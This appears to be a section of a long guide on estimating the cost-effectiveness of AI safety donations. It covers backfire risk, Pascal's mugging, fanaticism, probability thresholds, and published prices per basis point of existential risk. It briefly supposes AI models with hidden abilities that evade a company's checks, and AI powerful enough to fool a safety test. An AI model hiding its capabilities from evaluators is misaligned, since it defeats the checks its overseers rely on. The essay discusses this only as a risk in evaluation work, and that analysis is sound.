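Rethink Priorities doesn't list these figures in its introduction to the calculator, but it confirms the reasoning behind them. A project that might reduce a risk might also raise it, and the defaults give this a "nontrivial chance" for AI. Rethink Priorities also calls the tool inadequate for definitive comparisons and encourages users to enter their own numbers. The 96.4% is therefore a starting value, not a result from following up real projects.

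### What the defaults do to the founder's estimate

Suppose that the factor is 1.001 only if the work has its intended effect, and that a harmful effect would be equally large. The work has a 3.6% chance of having any effect, and if it does, the effect is 70% likely to be good and 30% likely to be harmful. The estimate should then be multiplied by 3.6% × (70% − 30%) = 1.44%. This reduces the expected fall in risk from 160 microdooms to 2.3, and the expected number of lives saved from 1.3 million to about 19,000, at a cost of $520 each.

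The result improves if the harm would be smaller than the benefit. Laura Duffy's 2023 scenarios for Rethink Priorities state the size of a bad effect as a fraction of the size of a good one. If Putera's last figure means that the harm is 30% as large as the benefit, the founder's organisation saves about 29,000 lives in expectation, at $340 each.

The founder has so far treated 1.001 as an average that already includes the 90% chance that no company adopts the test, so multiplying by 3.6% would count failure twice. Only the harm remains to be subtracted. With a 30% chance that adoption does equal harm, the estimate falls to 64 microdooms, or about 530,000 lives at $19 each. The 28-fold difference between this and the 19,000 comes entirely from what the founder meant by 1.001.

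A high chance of having no effect shrinks the estimate but can't turn it negative. Only the chance and the size of harm can do that. If good and bad effects are equally large, the estimate turns negative when more than half of the effects are bad. With the default 3.6% chance of any effect, the figures are:

| Chance that an effect is harmful | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
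| 10% | 38,000 | $260 |
| 30% | 19,000 | $520 |
| 45% | 4,800 | $2,100 |
| 48% | 1,900 | $5,200 |
| 50% | 0 | – |
| 55% | −4,800 | – |

The estimate depends heavily on the probability that the organisation's work does harm, and nobody can tell a 45% chance from a 55% chance by intuition. At 45%, the organisation still saves lives for less money than GiveWell's charities. At 48%, the cost per life saved is about the same, and at 55%, a $10 million donation would cause 4,800 deaths in expectation.

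If harm would be *k* times as large as the benefit, the estimate turns negative once the chance of harm passes 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 77% for harm 30% as large as the benefit, 33% for harm twice as large, and 9% for harm ten times as large. The founder's test might well resemble the last case, because it catches one class of dangerous system if it works, but companies that trust it too much might drop other precautions that would have caught several.

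Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, drew a similar lesson from Rethink Priorities' models. She said that the probability and consequences of backfiring are extremely important for projects with realistic effects, while projects with huge effects can withstand a fair chance of backfiring. That holds as long as the benefit outweighs the harm on average. If benefit and harm grow in proportion, enlarging the project never turns a negative estimate positive. Clatterbuck also reports that researchers usually expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars. The founder originally claimed 160, and the defaults reduce this to 2.3.

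Duffy's scenarios, from the same organisation in the same year, used a 20% or 90% chance of having an effect, compared with 3.6% in the defaults Putera quoted. Her scenarios were for $100 million projects, so some difference is reasonable. The least favourable one assumed a 20% chance of an effect, a 55% chance that the effect is good, and harm 0.1 to 1.0 times as large as the benefit. With harm at the midpoint of that range, the founder's estimate would be about 80,000 lives saved, four times the estimate from the defaults with harm as large as the benefit. Duffy found that projects with a 45% chance of harm were worse than doing nothing for a donor even slightly averse to making things worse.

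### Why simulations don't settle the sign

Running the model many times doesn't remove the difficulty. Rethink Priorities ran its calculator with 150,000 random futures at a time. When it allowed for a long human future, the average result for projects to reduce extinction risk swung between positive and negative from one run to the next, and settled only after billions of draws.

In the founder's case, the organisation has a 3.6% chance of changing the risk by 160 microdooms, up or down, so it changes humanity's fate in about 6 of every million futures. A batch of 150,000 futures contains fewer than one of these on average. About half of all batches would show no net effect and roughly one in eight would show net harm, even though the settings make good effects more than twice as likely as bad ones.

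A deeper problem arises if harm is more likely in the futures that matter most. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects tended to backfire in the same futures where humanity would spread fastest through space, their expected value could become massively negative. The calculator treated such quantities as unrelated. In the earlier example, surviving this century had a 10% chance of leading to a thousand centuries of human life and a 90% chance of leading to only five. If the founder's test has a 60% chance of doing harm in the long future and a 27% chance in the short one, the overall chance of harm is still about 30%, but the expected number of lives saved is now negative because nearly all the value lies in the long future. This could happen if AI powerful enough to make humanity permanently safe is also the AI most likely to fool the test.

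Leaving future people out, these are the founder's figures under each correction:

| Treatment of the founder's estimate | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Taken literally | 1.3 million | $7.50 |
| 30% chance of equal harm, failure already included in 1.001 | 530,000 | $19 |
| Adjusted towards the $5,000 prior, by the mean | 61,000 | $160 |
| The same, with a 30% chance of equal harm | 24,000 | $410 |
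| Rethink Priorities' defaults, harm 30% as large as the benefit | 29,000 | $340 |
| Rethink Priorities' defaults, harm as large as the benefit | 19,000 | $520 |

A donor shouldn't apply the 96.4% on top of the adjustment towards the prior, since both allow for projects that achieve little or nothing. The organisation still beats GiveWell's charities in every row, but these estimates depend on the assumption that it is more likely to help than to harm.

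Dickens told Hazem that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. He thought building this theory mattered more than adjusting a model's inputs. The founder could begin by getting companies to agree in writing that a pass doesn't replace their other checks. Under the defaults with equal harm, lowering the chance of harm from 30% to 20% would add nearly 10,000 expected lives. The founder would have to raise the chance that the work has any effect from 3.6% to 5.4% to gain as much.

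## Deciding whether to act on a very small chance

Even if the organisation is more likely to help than to harm, it will almost certainly change nothing, because the founder's estimate of 160 microdooms is only about a 1 in 6,250 chance. Some people think it is foolish to spend money, or a career, on odds like that.

### One in a billion

In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), a pseudonymous critic, multifoliaterose, accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of having an inflated view of his own importance. Yudkowsky was then trying to work out how to build "friendly AI", or AI that would be safe for humanity. In the discussion below the post, the critic put the probability that he would play a critical role in that project at less than one in a billion. Yudkowsky asked what the critic knew about friendly AI that he didn't. He also objected to ruling out a conclusion because it sounded grandiose and then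 reasoning backwards to the facts.

Another participant tested the figure by splitting it in two. The first factor was the chance that someone builds human-level AI reasonably soon. The participant put this at 80% but was willing to accept 1%. The second was Yudkowsky's chance of a critical role if that happened. Suppose there are ten such roles and chance alone decides which of *N* equally qualified people fill them. Then

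1% × 10/*N* = 1 in a billion

only if *N* is 100 million. By the participant's count, about 3.3 million people worked in all computing and mathematical occupations, and perhaps 1 in 100 of them had heard of friendly AI. With 80% in place of 1%, *N* would have to be 8 billion, more than the population of the world at the time.

The critic replied that the candidates were not equally qualified. The critic believed that some researchers in pure mathematics are many orders of magnitude more productive than others, and that the few people already working on friendly AI were unlikely to be among the most talented. The split also left out the possibility that someone would build an unfriendly AI first.

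Both points are fair, but they don't justify the critic's figure of one in a billion. With 33,000 candidates, the participant's formula gives 1 in 330,000. To lower that to one in a billion, Yudkowsky would have to be 3,000 times less likely than the average candidate to get a role, and the critic would have to be almost certain of it. Even a 1% chance that he was average would raise the figure to 1 in 33 million. The participant had chosen ten roles and a random draw for convenience, so the calculation showed that the critic was overconfident, but not that Yudkowsky's chance was good. Nobody had defined a "critical role" either, and one reader remarked that under one interpretation the probability was already 1, since Yudkowsky was the institute's main researcher.

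Someone else offered a rough model that gave at least 1 in 10,000, and pointed out that the critic only had to give it a little weight. If there is a 90% chance that the true figure is one in a billion and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 100,000. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes a similar point about elections: if a model gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, the possibility of a flaw in the model should pull the estimate back towards 50%. That starting point is sensible for an election with two candidates, but if ten people out of 7 billion will play a critical role in saving the world, the starting point for any one of them is 1 in 700 million, and a higher estimate requires evidence about that person.

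In 2014 multifoliaterose added a note regretting the post's negative tone and saying that its criticisms no longer applied to the institute.

### The mugger's offer

Averaging over models keeps people from assigning absurdly low probabilities, but it also leaves them open to manipulation. Yudkowsky himself had described this danger in 2007, in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if the victim refuses. Each ^ is an arrow in a notation for very large numbers. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of more than 7 trillion threes, each an exponent of the one below. The title refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a doubter should bet on God because the reward would be infinite.

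Disbelieving the stranger doesn't help much, because a few symbols can name a number so large that multiplying it by any ordinary tiny probability still leaves an enormous number of expected deaths. Some readers suggested that the possibilities cancel out, since the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if you pay. Others answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict, and with this many lives at stake, a slight difference is enough to justify paying. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain why refusing was right.

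*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. An unarmed mugger promises to return tomorrow with ten times the money if Pascal hands it over. Pascal gives that a 1 in 1,000 chance. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, Pascal sensibly lowers the probability. The mugger then claims magic powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, calculates that he would give up one happy day for an expected 100, and hands over the wallet.

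If he made a mistake, it was that he stopped lowering the probability as the promised reward grew. Karnofsky's adjustment towards a prior has much the same effect as continuing to lower the probability.

### Why a high risk is not enough

Whether the worry about very small chances applies to an action depends on the chance that the action averts a catastrophe, however likely the catastrophe is. Thornley (2026) explains this in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. People who work on AI safety therefore can't dismiss the worry, as they often do, by pointing out that a 20% risk of catastrophe is far larger than 1 in 10 quadrillion.

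In Thornley's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger in a dark alley offers to rig the coin for heaven in return for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but the stranger is almost certainly lying, so the high risk gives you no reason to pay.

Thornley nevertheless thought that most readers had a good enough chance of averting an AI catastrophe, partly because they are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, partly because many people who want something else are also a few introductions away from presidents. The chance of getting a message through may also be very small. If each person in a chain of four has a 10% chance of persuading the next, the message gets through 1 time in 10,000. If each has a 1% chance, it gets through 1 time in 100 million.

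One reader defended the original reply as an answer to a different question, whether a government should act. The reader argued that a high risk is a good reason for a government to act, because a government can probably do something about it. Thornley agreed, but thought it far too doubtful that one person could do something about it for that assumption to be left unstated.

Another reader argued that small chances can add up. If a huge number of people could together make heaven much more likely by each handing over a wallet, it would be silly for all of them to refuse because each contribution is tiny. The founder can make the same argument. If their effects multiply, a hundred organisations, each with an odds factor of 1.001, would together reduce a 20% risk to about 18.4%.

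Whether many small chances add up depends on why each chance is small. If each organisation works on a different weakness and has its own small chance of fixing it, a hundred organisations will achieve much more than one. But if all hundred rely on the same theory, and that theory is probably false, they will probably all fail.

### Following expected value at any odds

One response to the mugger is to accept the arithmetic. Philosophers call this view fanaticism. It holds that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is a prize so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the certain benefit.

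Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson finds it counterintuitive that the donor should fund the research, but argues that the alternatives to accepting this conclusion are worse.

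Wilkinson's simplest argument, which he credits to Nick Beckstead, is a series of trades. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion people seems better than saving one person for certain. Lowering the probability by a further 0.0001% of its current value also seems acceptable if the number saved becomes vastly larger. Anyone who accepts every such trade will get from certainty to the founder's 1 in 6,250 in about 8.7 million steps, and can go on to any probability above zero. To avoid this, a person has to refuse one of the trades, however many more people it could save. Wilkinson concedes that some people won't mind this much. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

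Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe the same choice in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021). They show that every theory must be reckless, timid or inconsistent in its rankings. A timid theory can pass up any gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. An inconsistent theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. He argues that although nobody lives long enough for very unlikely gambles to succeed, many people are making moral decisions, so even these gambles will succeed somewhere.

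*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) presents the hardest case for this view. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads will create an unimaginable number of happy planets, and tails will mean fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth. Satan will repeat the offer 20 million times, but even over all those tosses, the chance of heads ever coming up is only 1 in a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰). The prize is so large that accepting has the higher expected value, so Pascal accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years and gets nothing in return.

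Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a less fantastic version of Pascal's mugging. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint of ale, saying that the brewery also makes vaccines, is about to save humanity from a deadly disease, and needs another £2 for its electricity bill. Giving £2 to GiveWell's charities would save roughly 1/1,500 of a life. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, buying the pint would save more lives in expectation if its chance of saving humanity is above about 1 in 10¹⁹. Few people could honestly say the chance is lower than that, but even fewer would conclude that they ought to buy the pint.

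### Ignoring chances below a threshold

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed counting very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen lists three thresholds that later writers suggested. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. The philosopher Bradley Monton uses about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row as something that won't happen.

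If the founder's figures are right and credit divides evenly, the advice depends on who asks:

| Who is deciding | Chance of making the difference | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole organisation | 1 in 6,250 | Act | Act | Act |
| One of its ten staff | 1 in 62,500 | Ignore | Act | Act |
| A donor giving $100,000 | 1 in 625,000 | Ignore | Ignore | Act |

If we ignore chances below Buffon's threshold, the organisation is worth running but nobody should work for it. A hundred donors using Condorcet's threshold would each refuse to fund a project they would happily fund as a group.

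Risks can be divided in the same way. Kosonen points out that "extinction by asteroid" can be narrowed to "extinction by asteroid between one and two o'clock on 4 January 2055", and that any outcome described in enough detail falls below the threshold. A 1 in 10 risk from AI over a century averages about 1 in 365,000 per day, which both Buffon and Condorcet would ignore. Buffon's own example has the same flaw, because a man who ignored a constant daily risk of 1 in 10,000 for twenty years would be ignoring a 52% chance of dying.

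Kosonen considers this the wrong way to apply a threshold, and prefers to rank all the outcomes from worst to best and ignore both ends. That method still counts a 1 in 10 risk of catastrophe, however finely someone divides it. But people who follow rules that ignore small chances can also agree to a series of trades that leaves them certain to lose. Kosonen calls one version of this problem a difficult challenge.

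### Discounting numbers with weak support

A third approach considers where a probability came from more than how small it is. A lottery's organisers can prove that the chance of winning is, say, 1 in 100 million, whereas Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion was a guess that could have been wrong by any factor. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* criticises formal methods because they tend to treat a well-understood calculation and a poorly understood one as equivalent if they give the same expected value.

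Supporters of the formal methods can fairly answer that uncertainty alone doesn't lower an average. In a 2024 survey, people in the effective altruism movement chose between saving 1,000 years of healthy life for certain and a 1.5% chance of saving 100,000. The gamble is worth 1,500 years in expectation. One reader complained that nobody could know such a probability to within a percentage point. But if the true figure is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2.5%, the gamble is worth either 500 or 2,500 years, and the average is still 1,500.

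A donor who prefers the certain option on these grounds needs a reason to think the 1.5% is too high, and there often is one. Another reader chose the certain option because charities making such claims probably overestimate their chances. But a donor who has already lowered the probability for that reason shouldn't lower it again because it is poorly supported. A flat penalty on poorly supported numbers would also count against every first attempt to deal with a new danger, because there is no track record to support the estimate.

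So weak support is a good reason to look for bias and collect evidence, but a donor can't use it to work out how much to reduce the estimate. This approach is still the most useful of the three for the founder, because it focuses on something the founder can improve.

### Votes, seat belts and jet engines

People often act on small chances. Drivers fasten their seat belts even though they will almost certainly not crash on any given journey. Pilots train for engine failures, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging, even though *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash on no more than 1 in a million flights.

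But there are millions of flights and car journeys every year, so investigators can count the crashes and compare what happened to people with and without the precaution. A seat belt also takes only a few seconds to fasten, while the founder is asking for $10 million and fifty years of skilled work.

Voting is a closer comparison, because one vote hardly ever decides an election and the chance that it will has to be estimated with a model. Suppose 10,000 other people vote in a local election with two candidates. If each has a 55% chance of voting for the favourite, the chance of an exact tie is less than 1 in 10²³. If that probability is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 1,000. The first model assumes far too much certainty about the voters, as the critic in 2010 did about Yudkowsky. Anyone who doubts the second can look up how often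 similar elections ended in a tie or within a few votes of one.

(Some people vote for other reasons, such as to keep democracy working or to affect the winner's margin, so the fact that they vote doesn't show that they accept the gamble.)

### The founder's 1 in 6,250

By these standards the founder's chance isn't remarkably small. It is larger than the pilot's and far larger than Pascal's. Its support is much worse, as the evidence for each step in the founder's plan shows:

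| Factor | Founder's figure | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The leading AI companies adopt the test | 10% | Results of similar teams, to which the founder gives 3% |
| A catastrophe would otherwise happen | 20% | Forecasts that range from 0.12% to 20% and above |
| It involves a hidden ability that only this test finds | 8% | None |
| The companies act on the warning in time | 10% | How they have responded to earlier warnings |

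The organisation needs at most 0.4 microdooms to match GiveWell's charities, so it would still match them if the founder's estimate of 160 were 400 times too high. If the other three factors are right, the 8% could fall to 0.02% before the organisation did worse than those charities.

The averaging argument from 2010 gives the same threshold in another form. Suppose a donor thinks the founder's reasoning is probably worthless, and that if it is, the organisation would do neither good nor harm. If there is a 1 in 400 chance that the reasoning is right, the $10 million still saves about 3,300 people in expectation, at $3,000 each. If the chance is 1 in 4,000, the cost rises to $30,000 each.

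Unlike the mugger, who could answer every doubt by promising more happy days, the founder can't promise to save more than the 8.3 billion people who exist, so a donor who is sceptical enough can reasonably refuse. Counting future people largely removes that protection. With 10¹⁶ of them at stake and survival after this century guaranteed, bed nets would be the better choice only if the donor put the chance that the founder is right below about 1 in 500 million.

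Few people have any basis for choosing between 1 in 400 and 1 in 4,000, so the founder should try to find evidence for the 8%. Outside researchers sometimes find abilities in a released AI model that the company's own checks missed. The founder could collect 40 such cases and run the test on each model. The 8% can only be right if the test catches at least 8% of the hidden abilities that other tests miss. If it does, and the 40 cases are representative, the test has less than a 4% chance of catching none of them.

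## Comparing research, advocacy, training and global health

If the test catches some of those 40 hidden abilities, the founder will have better evidence for the 8%. A donor with $10 million still has to consider what else the money could fund, such as a campaign for stricter laws, a programme that trains new safety researchers, or bed nets. Comparing these options requires a common unit, and people have tried at least four.

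### Four units

| Unit | The founder's original claim in that unit |
|---|---|
| Odds factor | 1.001 |
| Dollars per basis point | $6.25 million |
| GiveWell-equivalent dollars | $5.3 billion |
| Relative judgement | For example, three times as valuable as another team's project |

An odds factor doesn't include a project's cost or the baseline risk, so a donor can't use it alone to compare the project with bed nets.

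A figure in dollars per basis point includes both, but a donor needs to know whether it applies to the next dollar spent or is an average over all the field's spending so far.

GiveWell-equivalent dollars are the amount a donor would have to give GiveWell's charities to save the same number of lives. At $4,000 per life, the founder's 1.3 million lives come to $5.3 billion. Hazem used this unit to value a safety career at $5.1 million a year, a figure that depends mostly on counting 90 billion people. A commenter pointed out that a student who went into business could donate the profits to AI safety instead of bed nets, and that matching the career's impact would then take much less than $1 million a year. If a safety group can hire an equally good beginner for $150,000, a donation of about that amount would replace the student's work. The $5.1 million figure is a fair comparison only for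 someone who would never fund AI safety.

### Asking people to compare projects directly

Relative judgements avoid some of these problems because nobody has to estimate the risk of catastrophe or the number of future people. Nuño Sempere has tried collecting such judgements.

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six effective altruism researchers to compare 15 very different research documents in pairs, which took each of them an hour or two. Answers varied greatly between researchers, and the same researcher could give inconsistent answers when similar comparisons were presented in a different form. A reader noticed that one participant's most and least valuable documents differed in value by about 5 orders of magnitude, while another's differed by more than 12.

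Later that year, Sempere (2022) ran a narrower exercise, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, in which six researchers estimated how much each grant had achieved compared with the others. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had made nine AI safety grants of more than $10,000 in 2018, long enough ago for people to know something about the results. The researchers were to value the grant rather than the project, since another funder might have paid for some of the projects anyway.

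Most of them made two sets of estimates. For the first, they compared pairs of grants in an app. For the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. To Sempere's surprise, one person's 90% intervals for the same grant often didn't overlap between the two methods. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, this happened with two of the five people who used both methods.

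The researchers then compared their two sets of answers and gave a best guess. One researcher assigned the Oxford grant 71% of the total value of all nine grants, although it made up only about a tenth of the money. Many of the others also put most of the value in a single grant. They considered several grants nearly worthless and disagreed about how much harm a grant could do.

About a month later the group discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again. This time their answers mostly agreed. On a scale where all the grants together are worth about 100, the narrowest of the six intervals for the Oxford grant was 48 to 90 and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000. All six overlap, but the widest would overlap with almost any answer, and another, which ran from below zero to 54, barely overlaps the narrowest. Sempere took the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy and listed group pressure as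 one possible cause. He had also given everyone a briefing that included some of his own opinions. A second, independent group would have been a better check.

The method is at least quick, taking between 2.6 and 4.9 hours of work per grant. Sempere guessed that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could cover every grant the movement makes in a year.

Converting relative values into lives still requires one absolute estimate. One participant offered one, guessing that a year of Christiano's work lowers existential risk by 0.03%. If that means 0.03 percentage points, the reduction is 300 microdooms, nearly twice what the founder claims for ten people over five years. If it means 0.03% of a 20% risk, the reduction is 60 microdooms.

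Relative judgements also work best between similar things. The discussion of *Relative value functions* gives the example of an organisation comparing its own projects. A reader there suggests that two forum posts can be compared on a shared measure such as readers' votes, and two conferences on one such as the number of connections people make. Neither measure helps to decide how many posts are worth one conference.

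### Prices people have published

In 2021 Linch Zhang, one of the six researchers in the experiment with documents, asked how much the effective altruism movement should be willing to pay to lower existential risk by one basis point. The replies to *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe?* (2021) included these:

| How the person reached the figure | Price per basis point |
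|---|---|
| Asking what sum they would feel unhappy about trading in either direction | $25 million |
| Assuming that a fund for long-term risks does 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities | $34 million to $340 million |
| Guessing how much the risk would rise if the movement lost $2 billion | $154 million |
| Zhang's own view, partly based on one project that people had become willing to fund | $100 million to $1 billion |
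| Gut feeling | $1 billion |
| Valuing 7 billion present lives at $5,000 each | $3.5 billion |
| Adding future people, with a yearly discount | $70 billion to $100 trillion |

The highest figure is 4 million times the lowest, but some of the methods are still worth copying. The person who answered $25 million had first thought of $50 million, then asked themselves whether they would take $100 million away from existing safety work in return for one basis point. They would not, so the true price had to be lower than their first figure.

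The figure of $154 million per basis point came from someone who thought the risk was 10% and would rise to 10.13% if the movement lost $2 billion of its $50 billion. The same person thought losing all $50 billion would raise the risk to 17%, which averages $71 million per basis point. On these guesses, the last dollars reduce the risk less than half as much as the average dollar.

Zhang's question also covered any event other than extinction that would permanently destroy over half the value that intelligent life from Earth could otherwise achieve.

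In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the range of $100 million to $1 billion was off the cuff, and worried that people would base too much further work on it. Nine days earlier, Sempere had already used the range to value a research centre. SoGive's *Thresholds 1* later took the median of the published answers, about £750 million per basis point, as a tentative standard for choosing charities, and included Zhang's warning beside it. A reader of SoGive's post thought that campaigns to slow AI down could easily achieve a basis point for $1 million.

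AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) estimated that lowering extinction risk by 0.01% would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year, but none of its data concerned AI. The low end came from geoengineering, which might remove a small risk of extinction from climate change for $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The high end came from cutting carbon emissions. Asteroid defence fell between them, at $58 billion a year.

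Those costs recur every year for the rest of the century, so over 86 years, without discounting, the range becomes roughly $100 billion to $300 trillion per basis point. The range also counts the whole cost of cutting emissions as spending to prevent extinction, although people cut emissions mainly for other reasons. AI Impacts acknowledged this, and noted that early spending on a neglected danger may achieve much more per dollar than a complete solution. A donor therefore can't use the range as a price for AI safety work.

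### What it is worth and what it costs

People who answered $3.5 billion and people who answered $25 million may not have disagreed about AI, because they were answering different questions. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, explains the difference with headphones. Good headphones are worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health, and he would pay $6,000 if he had no choice. But he can buy excellent ones for less than $500, so he shouldn't pay $6,000.

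The value of averting a catastrophe depends on the number of lives at stake and the value of each, whereas the going price of averting one depends on the cheapest projects a donor can find. GiveWell's figure for saving a life is also a going price. A commenter on *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* puts it at about 50 cents per extra day of life, and guesses that health systems in rich countries routinely spend thousands of dollars to postpone a death by a day.

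Jones uses the value that American policymakers put on a life, $10 million, which is about 2,500 times GiveWell's cost of saving one. He models what share of GDP a country should spend on reducing the risk from AI. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In the model, the best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with other inputs, the average was 8.1%, and a third of the simulations gave zero.

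The baseline figures in the March 2025 version are inconsistent, however. The spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 to each person at $10 million per life, but it costs each person about $134,000 (15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years). The model probably counts the value of life in years of income but the spending in ten-year periods. With both in the same unit, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. So even a very high value of life doesn't justify a particular programme without evidence of how much its spending would reduce the risk.

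Confusing worth with price can make almost any project look like a bargain. This table takes one of the lowest corrected estimates for the founder's organisation, 2.3 microdooms for $10 million, and values it in three ways:

| Yardstick | Price per basis point | Value of 2.3 microdooms | Value divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million for each of 330 million Americans | $330 billion | $7.6 billion | 760 |
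| $4,000 for each person now alive | $3.3 billion | $76 million | 7.6 |
| Sempere's median price for technical AI safety research | $26.7 million | $610,000 | 0.06 |

An American official could value the organisation at 760 times its cost, and a donor choosing between it and bed nets could value it at 7.6 times. The last row applies to a donor who has already decided to spend the money on AI safety, and that donor should probably fund something else. The row slightly undervalues the organisation, because the estimate of 2.3 microdooms allows for the harm that research might do and Sempere's price does not. Without that allowance, the founder's figure is 4 microdooms, worth about a ninth of the cost.

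Sempere had made this mistake himself in 2022, with the research centre. He assumed a 12% chance that someone would build human-level AI by 2030, a 30% chance that it would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. In that case, the centre's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. These figures multiply to 16 basis points, but he gave 8.1. A version that used ranges instead of single figures gave 52, but he then valued 72 basis points at Zhang's prices, which made the centre worth between $7.2 billion and $72 billion. Zhang's prices were the most a funder should be willing to pay. At $26.7 million per basis point, a donor could get the same 72 basis points by funding other research for about $1.9 billion.

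### Three thresholds

In an essay for SoGive, Sempere proposed three prices to help donors decide. He wrote it some years before posting it in July 2026, so the inputs are old.

The lowest threshold is about $5.4 million per basis point. He estimated that funders had $3 billion to $15 billion for reducing existential risk, and that the total risk was 7% to 30%. At $5.4 million per basis point, that money would be about enough to remove the whole risk, so funders should be eager to pay for anything cheaper. The threshold depends on how much money funders have. If that amount tripled, the threshold would rise to about $16 million, even if no project had improved.

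The middle figure, $26.7 million per basis point, is for technical AI safety research. He assumed that a field of 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years, had lowered the risk by somewhere between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. The resulting estimate runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $26.7 million. The mean cost in the same simulation is $94 billion, because a few simulated fields achieve almost nothing. A donor maximising expected lives should instead average the basis points per million dollars, which implies a cost of about $7.4 million per basis point.

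The highest cut-off is about $3 billion per basis point of catastrophic risk removed. Sempere based it on an imagined project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and removes a 100% risk of catastrophe, and he would reject a charity less efficient than that. For a donor who cares only about people now alive, GiveWell's figures give nearly the same cut-off, at $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion per basis point.

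The founder's original estimate of $6.25 million per basis point is slightly above the lowest threshold. Allowing for a 30% chance that the organisation does as much harm as the good it intended raises the cost to $16 million, which is still below the research benchmark. At 2.3 microdooms, the cost is about $430 million per basis point, which is still much more cost-effective than bed nets but 16 times the research benchmark.

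Conversions to this unit are easy to get wrong. In a review of earlier figures, Sempere converts a 0.6% reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion into $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the 0.6% means percentage points, it is 60 basis points, and the correct range is $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

### Why the kinds of work don't fit one scale

A campaign like ControlAI's spends its money pursuing one large outcome. If governments pass the law it wants, the effect may be huge, and if they don't, the signatures it collected may be worth very little. After a failure, a donor can't tell whether the campaign was a bad bet or a good one that was unlucky. A commenter on *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, the April 2026 calculation in years of life, asked how advocacy and governance would fit into an estimate per researcher. They fit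 poorly because adding a researcher adds roughly one researcher's output, whereas a campaign that wins nine-tenths of the votes it needs may have achieved nothing.

Research produces tools and findings that other people may use. A donor can see whether AI companies run the founder's test, or whether other researchers build on it, without waiting for a catastrophe. Sempere suggests counting such intermediate results and adjusting for their quality, but the donor would still have to judge how much a research paper is worth relative to a meeting with a minister.

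The value of training is the number of extra researchers it produces multiplied by what each achieves. To estimate that number, Sempere suggests comparing applicants who only just got a place with those who only just missed one. Suppose that two years later, 24 of 40 people just above the line are working in AI safety, compared with 16 of 40 just below it. The programme seems to have raised the chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points, but with so few people the margin of error is about 21 points either way. Pooling several years of applicants would narrow it. Even then, we would still have to guess how much each extra career reduces the risk.

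Researchers can give bed nets to some villages and not others and compare the number of deaths. GiveWell can start its estimate of lives saved from that difference. Researchers can't run a similar trial to measure reductions in existential risk.

### Money raised later as a measure of success

Some funders use later fundraising as a substitute for measuring impact. Manifund, which gives chosen individuals budgets to hand out, did this with a grant from August 2023. Those individuals had given $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how abilities develop inside AI models. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

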